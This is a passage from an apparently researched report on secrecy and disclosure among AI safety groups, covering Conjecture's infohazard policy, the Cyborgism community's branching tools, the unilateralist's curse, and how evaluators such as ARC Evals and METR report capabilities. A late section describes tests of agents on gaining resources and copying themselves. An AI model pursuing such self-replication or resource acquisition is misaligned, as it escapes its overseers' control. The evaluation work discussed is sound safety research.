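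If we don't assume that people leak independently, we can only give a range for the probability that everyone keeps the secrets. For thirty people who are each 99% reliable, it is at least 70% (if no two people ever leak together) and at most 99% (if either everyone leaks or nobody does). Conjecture's 74% is close to the bottom of that range. For people who are 95% reliable, the range is 0 to 95%, so the true figure could be far from the calculated 21%. Shared habits raise the true figure, so the calculation probably overstates the danger of telling everyone.

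A bigger problem is that the percentages are given without a time period. Conjecture itself observed that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for a month, and each month is independent of the last, the chance that all 30 people keep quiet for a year is only about 3% (0.99³⁶⁰).

The practical conclusion that secrets should stay in small groups still holds. Conjecture also wanted to have few secrets, because people lose track when there are many. It therefore applied secrecy to whole projects or code repositories instead of individual ideas, and accepted that this would keep harmless material secret too.

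The calculation does not include the chance that outsiders find a prompting method independently. If that chance is 10% each month, the method has a 28% chance of staying secret for a year (0.9¹²), even if no employee leaks it.

### A prompting method goes in

Suppose that a Conjecture researcher, working on a public project about how base models imitate people, notices something useful. When the researcher lays out a problem as the minutes of a meeting, in which named experts correct each other, the model solves far more problems. The experts' corrections could also help alignment researchers to check arguments. (The case is invented, but the steps are Conjecture's.)

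The researcher should not mention this to nearby colleagues. Conjecture advised staff in this position to speak privately to the project lead or the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was Leahy, and to assume that the idea was risky until they learned otherwise. A new secret project can then investigate the format while the original project stays public.

The coordinator and the project lead were to meet to discuss what the project covered, where information about it already existed, who knew and who should know, and whether it should be secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project was open to stated groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but Conjecture discouraged this level because the boundaries of a group are vague. Anyone could hear about a public project, although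 Conjecture still asked staff to use discretion.

The researcher can ask for the project to be secret and will normally get it, because the coordinator has to justify a refusal but nobody has to justify the secrecy. Millidge's four conditions, from a year later, would require secrecy to be justified instead.

The group's hardest decision is what exactly to keep secret, and the rules give little help with it. If only the minutes format is secret, members can still discuss the general idea of simulated experts who correct each other, and a listener could rebuild the format from that in an afternoon. Making the general idea secret would cover half of the public project, as well as things people have been posting on blogs for years. Conjecture knew that ideas are much harder to contain than repositories and projects, and tried to contain them by putting them inside one or the other. That works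 well for a training technique with several thousand lines of code, but not for a prompt that a person can memorise.

Once the project is secret, it needs an access document that lists everyone who knows the secret, always including the coordinator. The document also lists any information that members have agreed to let out, which Conjecture called the whitelist. For example, the group might whitelist the statement that it studies how models imitate meetings. Everyone who knows the secret has to agree to the entry, and a whitelisted statement only becomes private, so members still can't post it on a forum. Members also move existing notes into a restricted folder, and from then on should share information by word of mouth where possible.

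Conjecture accepted that writing helps people coordinate, but writing also leaves traces. Staff might delete a secret from a Google document and forget that the version history still contains it. Conjecture's preference for speech over writing works badly for prompting, because the exact wording of a prompt often matters and the evidence that it works consists of transcripts.

The group soon wants to add a colleague who is good at designing tests. A member suggests this to the project lead, who tells all current members and gives them a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. If nobody does, the coordinator can still veto the newcomer, but is supposed to do so only because of private information. For instance, the coordinator might know that the colleague already works on another secret project that would be dangerous in combination with this one.

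In the comments on Conjecture's post, someone from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought that this arrangement would slow everything down. A person who has great power over a project but little contact with it tends to become a bottleneck. Researchers then stop asking, and a collaborator who could have sped up the work joins months late or never. The commenter suggested a set of deadlines for the coordinator:

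| Request | Suggested response time |
| --- | --- |
| Share a private project with a particular person | The same day, ideally within 3 hours |
| Add a collaborator to a secret project | 2 days |
| Change a project's level of secrecy | An opinion within 5 working days; if the answer is yes, a plan under way within 2 weeks of the request |

The deadlines matter more for prompting than for most research. A group can test a new prompt in a day, so even a two-day wait for permission to involve someone may last longer than the experiment.

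### Getting it out again

After three months, the group has confirmed that the format works and wants alignment researchers elsewhere to use it. The project can move from secret to private only if every member and the coordinator agree. Moving it from private to public requires every member to agree again and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company to approve. The outsiders Conjecture was considering were Yudkowsky, Christiano and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all of whom had commented on the policy.

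If any member could publish alone, the decision would fall to whoever was most optimistic about the consequences, and that person might be mistaken. Requiring unanimity gives the decision to the most pessimistic member, who might also be mistaken, but Conjecture preferred to risk wrongly withholding information because that mistake is reversible.

But unanimous agreement gets harder as the group grows, because each new member might refuse, just as each might leak the secret. If each member is 95% likely to approve and decides independently, all members of a group of five will approve 77% of the time, and all members of a group of ten only 60%. One commenter on Conjecture's post pointed out that this makes secrecy harder to relax when more people already know the secret, even though such a secret is also more likely to leak. The commenter preferred a rule in which the number of approvals required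 grows more slowly than the group. The rule also gives a researcher who hopes to publish a reason to keep useful colleagues off the list.

The commenter from Lightcone opposed consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast, and proposed that one person own the decision, perhaps with some number of colleagues able to block it. They expected the outside reviewers to be slower still, since in Lightcone's experience work that should take an outsider days often takes months. One possible remedy was to give the reviewers a vote and have them promise to answer within, say, a month.

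Even a month's delay matters a lot when other people are about to find the same method. If they will find the minutes format in two months, a one-month review uses up half of the time in which publishing would help alignment researchers, though it also removes half of the harm. For a training technique that nobody else will discover for three years, a month hardly matters, and careful review seems much more sensible.

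The outcome would also depend heavily on the reviewers. A panel that shared Christiano's guess that the world regains half of each day of acceleration would approve many releases that a panel expecting to regain nothing would block. Conjecture gave the reviewers no standard to apply, so a different set of people would face the same question that the group could not answer at the start.

Conjecture allowed staff to make a public project secret only when the information was particularly sensitive, and warned that trying to do so might draw attention to it. It treated anything posted on LessWrong or a public chat channel as permanently public. If the researcher had posted one transcript in the minutes format before noticing how well it worked, the best course would probably be to leave the post alone.

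### Admitting that secrets exist

Conjecture did not want its staff to lie about its secrets. Under a rule it called "meta-honesty", they should not volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if someone asked directly, they should admit that they followed a policy of withholding information and explain why. For example, if a researcher from another organisation asked at a conference what Conjecture was working on, an employee could describe the public projects and add that private and secret ones existed.

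The advice on good habits, however, is that staff should usually avoid implying that infohazards exist and should talk about other work instead. Staff can follow both pieces of advice by admitting that they keep secrets in general while avoiding particular topics. They conflict when someone asks, for example, whether laying out a problem as meeting minutes helps. If an employee refuses to discuss a format only when it works, the questioner learns which formats to try. To avoid this, staff would have to refuse just as often to discuss formats that don't work, which takes discipline and makes ordinary conversation tiresome.

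A commenter on Conjecture's post suggested preparing approved statements that staff could rehearse. Colleagues would check in advance what a clever listener could infer from each one, so nobody would have to work that out during a conversation. The commenter admitted that the collection of statements would itself be highly sensitive.

Conjecture's rules also cover outsiders who have the same idea. If someone at an informal gathering describes an idea close to a secret project, an employee may listen and find out how far the person has got, but may not discuss the project, even if the two might never meet again. If someone is talking about such an idea in public, the employee may warn them of the risk only if confident that the warning will give nothing away. That is nearly impossible with a prompting method, because warning someone about it suggests that it works.

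Hearing that a stranger already uses the minutes format is also strong evidence that the secret is no longer worth much. Any employee may propose a change of level, but nobody has to. Conjecture's quarterly review required project leaders to check that the lists of people and whitelisted information were up to date, but not that the secret was still secret. For prompting methods, that would have been the most useful check.

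### Leaks and dismissals

Conjecture asked staff and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone, including senior leaders, who intentionally broke the policy would be fired immediately. The coordinator decided whether a leak was intentional, and did so in view of everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide instead, possibly with outside review. Between organisations, where no such penalty existed, Conjecture relied on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought was enough in a field as small as alignment.

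Conjecture promised to treat mistakes more leniently, particularly in the first months, and wanted staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. An employee who revealed a secret in conversation was supposed to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the listeners. This seems wise, because the listeners would learn from a hurried request to keep quiet about the minutes format that it mattered. But the person who judged whether a slip was an accident also had the power to fire the employee, which may make people hesitate to confess.

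Conjecture treated loneliness as a security risk because someone who felt isolated was more likely to leak. Most of its staff were young immigrants who socialised largely with colleagues, and much of their conversation was about projects. The company considered making sure that nobody worked only on secret projects, and adding a trusted friend to a project who would know its outline but not its details, but it guaranteed neither. It also warned staff against bragging to romantic partners. If one employee made an exception for a partner, every colleague would have to judge whether that partner could be trusted, and the employee would have to do the same for all of their colleagues' partners.

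### One person who sees everything

Only the coordinator was on every access list. Conjecture wanted staff to have someone to consult about hard cases, and it wanted whoever ran the company to know what it was working on and what it was deliberately avoiding.

The commenter from Lightcone worried that Leahy would find it hard to think about strategy if nobody else knew enough to discuss it with him, and suggested that at least two people should know everything. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), written anonymously by two people, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, argued that the policy centralised power in the chief executive even more than is usual at a technology company. Employees who may not know that a project exists cannot judge the company's strategy, or tell whether their employer is adding to the danger it was founded to reduce.

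The critics pointed out that staff often hold technology companies to account by protesting or leaving. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI project, after its employees protested, and some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. Employees cannot protest or resign over a project they do not know about. The critics did not know how much Conjecture kept from its staff, so they were unsure how serious the problem was in practice, but their objection is hard to dispute as a reading of the rules. A second person with full access would have given Leahy someone to talk to, but if that person were another founder, ordinary employees would have been no better informed.

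The outside reviewers would not have solved this either, because their approval was required only before a project became public, and a project that stayed secret might never reach them. An especially harmful project, or one kept secret for no good reason, could continue for years while only Leahy could compare it with the rest of the company's work.

The *Critiques* also questioned how long the policy would last. As far as the critics knew, either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn it. Leahy had planned in 2019 to release his own reproduction of GPT-2 until others persuaded him to wait, had argued in 2021 that releasing large models would help alignment, and in 2022 had adopted one of the most restrictive policies at any AI company. The critics doubted that the policy would hold under commercial pressure.

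Leahy denied that Conjecture marked a deep change in his beliefs, since EleutherAI had always decided case by case what to release. He may well be right, but that does not answer the concern. A policy that depends on one person's judgement can change whenever that judgement does, and partners who shared secrets with Conjecture had no other guarantee. In its published reply, Conjecture called the critique a hit piece, declined to answer it point by point, and did not address the criticism of the infohazard policy.

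### What became of the policy

Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), published four months after the rules, reported that they were binding on all employees. Many people and organisations had expressed support, but none had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted such a policy privately. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable models. Anthropic said that it weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases, but it published less of its procedure than Conjecture did.

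Conjecture published its policy partly so that organisations with matching rules could talk more freely, but the lack of adopters undercut this aim. A private project shared with another laboratory stays private only if that laboratory also protects it. Without a common policy, Conjecture would have had to negotiate terms each time it shared a project, which publishing the policy was meant to help avoid.

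In the same retrospective, Conjecture decided to publish its research faster and with less polish, except where infohazards were involved. A reader of the original post had asked for a follow-up after six months, noting that an honest one might itself leak something. The retrospective included no figures for secret projects, leaks, or requests to publish. Such figures would have revealed little about any method, and would have let other groups judge whether unanimity and outside review were as slow as the commenters feared. Conjecture kept using the policy, and in 2023 critics complained that it was withholding details of its new research plan on infohazard grounds.

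A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), was still on the company's website in September 2025 under its original date. The three levels, the access documents, the coordinator's powers and the penalty of dismissal had not changed. The coordinator's successors were now listed mostly by job title. The policy no longer named possible outside reviewers, although members still needed the approval of "external trusted sources" and a later passage still referred to the missing list. Conjecture had also removed its promise to write better guidelines for deciding which projects to make secret, without adding any, so the clause that covers prompting methods was as vague as it had been in 2022.

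In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The published rules do not cover the company's closure. A project can stop being secret only if the coordinator and every member agree, and after a closure they may work for different employers, with nobody responsible for asking them.

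## Sharing selectively among users of base models

Conjecture could dismiss an employee who leaked a secret, but most people who experimented with base models had no common employer, and any of them could post a prompt or a program. Many met on LessWrong or Discord. When Kees and Janus posted *Cyborgism* in February 2023, they wanted to build a research community out of these people and had to work out how the community would keep its tools from speeding up the research it feared.

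### What Kees and Janus planned to keep back

*Cyborgism* uses "cyborg" to mean a person who steers a base model so closely that it works as an extension of their own thinking. It proposes building more tools like Loom, the branching interface, and training alignment researchers to use them. In an appendix, Janus describes generating several continuations of a passage (usually fewer than five, occasionally a hundred), picking one, and branching again within about a paragraph. Janus writes very little by hand and steers mostly by choosing among continuations. The largest tree made this way ran to about 10,000 pages.

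Kees and Janus saw two ways in which this could speed up dangerous AI. First, each choice a user makes is a record of human judgement, and someone could train a model on those records to make the choices itself. They expected this to be a constant temptation because it would save so much effort. Second, capabilities researchers could adopt the tools. Kees and Janus worried about this most and called it "the weakest link". They warned that researchers who have got so far by trial and error, without much understanding of how intelligence works, might gain a lot from thinking better.

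Kees and Janus proposed two "soft barriers": the community could refrain from demonstrating new tools in public, and it could avoid building tools that work without setup. Both rely on other people's lack of interest, so Kees and Janus expected them to work worst for the most useful tools. Few outsiders will spend a weekend getting a tool to run if it saves an hour a week, but they will if it doubles a researcher's output. The researcher's results will also draw attention to such a tool, even without a demonstration.

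If the barriers seemed too weak, the community would keep significant parts of its work closed-source and restrict access to new tools. If the risks still seemed too great, it would abandon a line of work or shut the project down. Kees and Janus did not propose a test for moving from one step to the next or say who would decide.

One commenter doubted that the stakes were so high. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest, and here that part is the human. The commenter would have been very surprised by even a 50% increase in the rate of research, which would require making a third of a researcher's work instantaneous. If this is right, the tools offer little to either side. Janus's experience gives this view some support. GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, and Janus valued it mostly for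 what long use taught about how such models behave.

### What was already public

By then the basic idea had been public for two years, since Reynolds and McDonell published their paper on it in February 2021. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the public Loom repository, socketteer's *loom*, to the same month. By April 2024, 959 people had bookmarked it and 64 had made their own copies. It carries a warning that the code is "unstable and poorly documented". A public manual, also called *loom*, links to recordings of people using the program, including one of a 45-minute session.

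An idea could be public without becoming well known. Janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting and why it works in 2020, and recalled that the wider field took another two years to recognise it.

A reader who had tried Loom commented on the *Cyborgism* post that it was fun but frustrating, and asked for a video demonstration. Someone replied with a video and a playlist, explaining that the open-source version was old and hard to use, that the newer versions were "proprietary or not publicly accessible", and that anyone interested should send a private message. Sharing the newer software only with people who asked for it was selective, but the person who replied gave no safety reason for it.

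The same post included a screenshot of Bonsai, a version of Loom that Conjecture hosted for its own use. Readers who searched for it found no public copy, and community members described it as Conjecture's intellectual property. Conjecture's infohazard policy may well have covered it, but companies also have ordinary reasons to keep their software private. A later phone app, *Loom*, is also "currently proprietary". Its developer offers test access through Discord, is happy to discuss the code, and does not mention safety.

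| Item | Who could get it | Reason given for any limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and essays on branching text | Anyone | None needed |
| The original Loom | Anyone | None, though it was unfinished and hard to use |
| Newer versions of Loom, 2023 | People who asked privately | Some were proprietary; no reason given for the rest |
| Bonsai | Conjecture | Company property |
| GPT-4 base model | Researchers whom OpenAI chose | The owner's decision |
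| Future cyborg tools | Alignment researchers, if the plan worked | Safety |

Safety was the stated reason for withholding only the tools that Kees and Janus had yet to build, so a closed version of Loom was not necessarily a sacrifice for safety. The slow spread of branching interfaces doesn't show that soft barriers work either, because the original program was difficult to install and needed an account with a model supplier, which would have put off most people anyway.

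The community was partly closed. Kees and Janus mentioned a Discord server in the post, and a reader had to ask how to get an invitation. Most of what members told each other there is not on record, although Janus later copied some of it into public posts.

### The model's owner decides

A branching interface works best with a base model, but the owners of the strongest base models rarely let people use them. Rachel Freedman, in *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, recalled a programme that gave perhaps five to ten researchers access to GPT-4 before its release. They had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the programme existed, which Freedman thought was because OpenAI wanted to hide GPT-4's existence. After the release, OpenAI's application form offered the base model to a limited number of researchers studying alignment or the risks of AI.

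In *Impressions from base GPT-4*, posted in November 2023, the LessWrong user mishka asked what those researchers had found. Janus answered at length while still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the model's output, and blacked out one passage but none of the advice on how to use the model. Janus generated four 100-token continuations at a time, and four were almost always enough. Earlier base models would continue partly coherent prompts, often by turning them into something surreal. GPT-4 handled muddled text much less well, and sometimes produced a complaint about the gibberish and ended the text. Including text from an assistant model in the prompt could make GPT-4's output dull and repetitive.

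OpenAI's restriction covered the model's output but left Janus free to publish the method. A safety group worried about spillover would have done the reverse, showing what the model could do but not how to get it to do so. Some output became public anyway. A friend at OpenAI had been sending the humorist Simon Rich jokes written by an unreleased model. In August 2023, Rich published some of the model's work in *Time* under the name "base4", which the commenter gwern took to be the GPT-4 base model.

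The same friend had earlier helped with a book of poems by code-davinci-002, an older base model, but withdrew when Rich and his co-editors began to call the model an author. The friend explained that many people thought it was important for the industry that AI be considered a mere tool, so that users could hold the copyright. This concern about copyright is another reason for discretion that is unrelated to safety.

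Outsiders have not gained much access since. OpenAI reopened its programme for researchers in February 2025, offering up to $1,000 of credit for its publicly available models, with no mention of the GPT-4 base model. In July 2026 it offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) noted that this did not include model weights and training data, a central request from people who study AI itself. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. Their safety concern is what people might do with the model, whereas Kees and Janus worried about a technique spreading to capabilities researchers.

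Loom's users can get around the restriction by using a weaker model. The public repository now includes instructions for running the smallest base version of Meta's Llama 3 on a home computer, which doesn't require anyone's permission.

### One optimist is enough

Kees and Janus ended their post by warning that when well-meaning people act independently, one of them may do something that most of them think is harmful. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, which many others could have done earlier but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

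Suppose N groups each have the same tool, that releasing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a probability p of wrongly judging release to be safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one releases it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten groups each release the tool with probability p = 10%, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, so the tool gets out 65% of the time. With three groups it gets out 27% of the time, and with thirty, 96%. The calculation resembles Conjecture's about leaks, except that here the tool gets out because a group thinks releasing it is best, not because someone breaks a promise.

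The value of p depends on how harmful the release would be. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that the error in each group's estimate of the value follows a bell curve. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of that error, each group has a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one group releases the tool is then about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten. If the harm is twice as large, the chance with ten groups falls to 21%. The curse is therefore strongest for mildly harmful tools, about which sensible people disagree, and most prompting methods are probably of that kind.

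The same reasoning applies to rules that let any one member block a release. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Conjecture's unanimity requirement likewise let any member block a release.

Bostrom and colleagues offered three remedies. First, groups can pool and discuss their evidence, although describing a tool's success to nine other groups may itself be the disclosure in dispute. Second, they can agree to follow a common decision even when they privately disagree, for example by deferring to an institution. A group of scientific journals did this when they agreed to screen papers that might help someone build biological weapons, but Loom's users had no such institution. Third, each group can allow for the curse when it decides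 on its own.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a later LessWrong post, develops this last remedy. A group's choice matters only if every other group stays silent. A careful group should therefore ask what the others' silence suggests about the tool, and will usually become less keen to publish. But if everyone reasons this way, silence stops being informative, and a group might as well trust its own impression after all. In *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, the way out is for each group to publish with some probability when its impression is favourable. With fifteen groups, impressions that are right 75% of the time, and equal concern about both kinds of mistake, that probability is about 15%. The post's formulas then give these results:

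| How fifteen groups decide | A harmful tool gets released | A beneficial tool stays private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows its own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting does far better because it uses all fifteen impressions, but it requires the groups to know about each other and accept the result. The calculation also assumes that the impressions are independent. Fifteen groups that read the same forum and chat on the same server may provide the equivalent of only three or four independent impressions.

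It is also hard to tell why people in this community haven't released a tool. Modern versions of Loom have stayed closed largely for commercial reasons or because nobody had finished them. A developer who sees that none has been released might mistakenly infer that others had judged it dangerous, and hold back their own version as a result.

Some people reject the idea that unilateral action is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the published version of Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) admits that history does not clearly support restraint. Many useful things have happened because one person ignored everyone else. The 65% figure does not settle this, since it assumes that release is harmful. If release is beneficial, ten groups acting alone will almost certainly deliver the benefit,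 which is why people arguing about cyborg tools keep returning to whom the tools help.

### Should cyborg software be open?

A developer of one such tool addressed that question in *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, a LessWrong post apparently from late 2024. The tool let users arrange blocks of text, combine them into prompts with their own code, and display the answers so they were easier to browse. The developer gave two arguments for releasing it.

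The first is that public discussion of AI lags behind what AI can do, because people judge a model by what they see through an ordinary chat window. The draft expresses this as a formula:

discourse lag = C × (A_best − A_current)

Here C is the model's capability, A_best is how much the best possible interface would amplify it, and A_current is how much the interfaces people actually use amplify it. If a model has a capability of 10, and the best interface would double it while the usual one multiplies it by 1.5, the lag is 10 × (2 − 1.5) = 5. If a later model has a capability of 40 and interfaces stay the same, the lag grows to 20. The developer thought the lag made it harder to influence policy, raise money or persuade anyone that the technology was dangerous, and that releasing better tools would help by raising A_current.

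Nobody knows A_best, so nobody can measure the lag. The draft also does not mention that the ability people can use, C × A_current, and the lag always add up to C × A_best. So a new interface that reduces the lag by 5 also gives people, including capabilities researchers, 5 more units of usable ability. The case for openness holds only if the benefit of greater public understanding outweighs the harm from that extra ability.

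The second argument is that the developer's tool would mostly help alignment researchers. It was made for reading, writing and persuading, which take up more of their time than they do for capabilities researchers. Capabilities researchers write code and run experiments on large numbers of chips, and they already have excellent coding tools. Kees and Janus had hoped for something similar, though both they and the developer made an exception for alignment work that studies the insides of models.

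The developer showed an earlier draft to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published its objections, but could not find a good answer to them. The objections were that people who learn how powerful AI is may decide to build more of it, and that many researchers who fully accept the danger work on capabilities anyway.

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made a similar objection in the comments and took it further. Leake tentatively thought that the harm from people who see powerful AI and want to build it outweighs the benefit from people who see it and become afraid. Leake argued that a single capable builder could kill everyone, and that the frightened people would struggle to stop every builder. If nobody advertises what AI can do, Leake expected, the people who know will more often be those who thought hard about it on their own, and they are more likely to be careful. Leake's main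 complaint about OpenAI was that it had turned its models into popular products.

The developer replied that the public would find out eventually, at the latest when a more advanced AI built such tools itself, and that humanity would then face abilities it had had no chance to prepare for. Leake agreed that the public would find out but wanted this to happen later, because the world has to be saved first. On this view, containment is worthwhile even if it only delays disclosure, provided that someone uses the extra time well.

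The developer conceded that good tools let people experiment, and that experiments can contribute to AI research in ways nobody foresees, giving the example of chain of thought, which OpenAI trained into its o1 model. The developer also came to think that a tool should favour alignment over capabilities overwhelmingly, not just somewhat. A follow-up comment mentioned a new post on sharing and secrecy in general, but the developer had still not worked out whether such interfaces help alignment or capabilities more.

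### Now that models write the code

Models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, which weakens the claim that tools for reading and writing favour alignment. In an example with invented numbers, a capabilities researcher spends 70% of the week on code and 30% on reading, planning and writing, while an alignment researcher does the reverse. A cyborg tool doubles the speed of everything except coding. The capabilities researcher then finishes a week's work in 85% of the time, an 18% gain in output, while the alignment researcher gains 54%.

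Now let coding become ten times faster for both. The capabilities researcher's 70% shrinks to 7%, so reading, planning and writing take up most of what is left, and the same tool matters much more:

| | Capabilities researcher | Alignment researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the tool when people write the code | 18% | 54% |
| Gain from the tool when coding is ten times faster | 68% | 92% |

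The alignment researcher still gains more, but only about a third more, down from three times as much. That is well short of the overwhelming advantage the developer wanted. If models also take over choosing experiments, tools for human steering will matter less to both researchers, as the commenter who cited Amdahl's law expected.

Keeping the software secret has also become less useful, because anyone who knows what it should do can have a model write it. *First Cloth* (2026) describes the first test of a new branching interface named coloom, on 9 June 2026. A researcher named Clément had planned the interface with Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Fable 5 built the backend (the part that stores the tree and calls the models) in a day. The test tree had one fork, and its two branches became different stories.

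Janus took months of daily use to invent the design, but rebuilding part of it took one day. The design has been public since 2021, so a group that withholds its own code today may delay a determined imitator by only a few days. The containment Leake argued for would have to apply to ideas that nobody has described yet.

Some people who once considered withholding tools now publish about them. Kees and Sofia Vanhanen posted *Pantheon Interface* on LessWrong in July 2024, and by early 2026 the forum's *Cyborgism* tag page listed several more recent posts on interface design. Outsiders have more trouble getting access to the model than to the interface. Clément still had access to the GPT-4 base model, which generated both branches in coloom's first test. Someone without that access could build the same interface in a day but would have to run it on a base model with open weights.

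## Reporting what models can do without giving away the methods

Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, have to share their findings for them to be useful, whereas a group that builds a branching interface for its own use can keep quiet about it. On 1 August 2023 ARC Evals published results from tests of four agents that ran on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The twelve tasks related to gaining resources, making copies of themselves and coping with obstacles, and the agents completed only the easiest. In a note added that day to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano pointed out that ARC Evals had left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. He thought it should eventually share much more of this.

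### Why readers need the method

A test for dangerous abilities can underestimate a model if its prompts don't bring out what the model can do. Kojima and colleagues more than quadrupled GPT-3's score on an arithmetic test by adding one sentence to their prompts. An evaluator who didn't know that sentence would have reported that the model was bad at arithmetic, and readers who couldn't see the prompt would have had no reason to doubt the report.

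Readers most need to know the method when the result is reassuring. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability, regardless of the prompt used. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough to elicit it. Readers can judge which only if they know what the evaluator tried. ARC Evals mostly reported failures, and it left out the details a sceptic would have wanted in order to assess them.

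High scores can mislead too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave an example in a 2025 call for proposals. Leading models scored under 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when it came out, and OpenAI later reported 25% for its o3 model. But OpenAI ran that test itself, let the model use much more computation, and had access to the benchmark. A reader who saw only the scores would credit the whole improvement to the model.

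Open Philanthropy wanted evaluators to document the base model, the prompts, the agent software and any other enhancements. It also asked for research on how to measure the human effort that goes into prompts and agents. With such a measure, an evaluator who wants to keep a method private could report, for example, that two engineers spent three weeks improving the agent, without revealing what they built.

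### What each part of a report gives away

An evaluator can publish some parts of a report and withhold others:

| Part | What a developer can learn from it | What readers can't judge without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | That the ability exists and may be worth pursuing | How capable the model is |
| Task | What to train the next model on | Whether the test measures the danger in question |
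| Prompt | Wording to copy at once | Whether the evaluator asked well |
| Agent code | A working program to build on | Whether a better agent would have succeeded |
| Transcript | Often the prompt, and where the agent goes wrong | Why the model failed |

Aside from concerns about speeding up AI, evaluators have reason to withhold tasks because public tasks can end up in a model's training data, and later scores may then reflect memorization. Open Philanthropy recommended keeping a representative set of tasks private and reporting how scores on the public and private sets differ.

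Something similar could work for agents. Suppose an evaluator's best agent completes 35% of the tasks and a simple agent completes 20%. The evaluator could publish both scores but only the simple agent's code. Outsiders could then reproduce the 20% and would have to trust the evaluator only about the remaining 15 percentage points.

Transcripts are harder to replace. Suppose an agent succeeds in two runs out of ten, and three of the eight failures happened because a website didn't load. Its score is 20%, or 29% without those three runs. Readers could see this from the transcripts, but a capabilities researcher could also use the other five failures as a list of things to fix. A count of failures by cause would give readers most of what they need and reveal less, although they would have to trust whoever did the counting.

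### Asking the field

Christiano thought small groups should not act against the consensus on risk, but believed most researchers who think about AI safety favoured sharing. He said he would become more sceptical if most turned out to oppose it. A few weeks later Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked some of these researchers a related question.

The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was planning two calls for research, which Cotra (2023) announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. One was for benchmarks of language model agents, and the other was for wider studies of what language models can do in the real world. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. She ran a survey to check that the plan was not a case of the unilateralist's curse.

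Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. Asked for their overall view, leaving aside other uses of the money, they answered:

| Overall view of the calls | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 47 people asked, 25 were in favour, which would be a 53% majority even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed. Respondents' first instincts were more mixed, with 16 positive and 11 torn. Most said they had formed their own views, and 25 rated their independence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

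This is good evidence that many people in the field accepted some acceleration for the sake of better measurement. It is weaker evidence that they supported publishing methods, because Cotra did not ask about prompts, agent code or transcripts. The calls excluded projects to build more capable agents, and applicants could reduce the risk by keeping a benchmark private. Cotra also chose whom to ask, though she tried to include every major school of thought. She sent them a one-page summary of the risks and benefits.

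The written answers suggest limits to the support. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive and thought projects under $1 million were probably good, but he thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training a leading model on a large variety of games. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had no idea whether the calls would help. He worried that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they revealed dangerous abilities. If he is right, much of the benefit that Christiano expected from sharing disappears, even if the tests are accurate.

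### From ARC Evals to METR

ARC Evals separated from its parent, the Alignment Research Center, and became METR in December 2023, according to METR's list of updates. Within two weeks it offered the public a bounty for hard tasks to test agents on.

METR (2026) reported that it had released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, as open source, and that at least one government unit was to use it. METR had also published notes on how its modelling assumptions affect its estimates of the length of tasks AI can handle. These releases help outsiders run their own tests and dispute METR's numbers. They provide part of what Christiano wanted in 2023, though a testing platform does not reveal how METR prompted a particular model.

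METR is stricter with what it learns from AI companies. ARC Evals could decide whether to publish details of its own agents, but this information belongs to the developers. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, twice as many as Conjecture had. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

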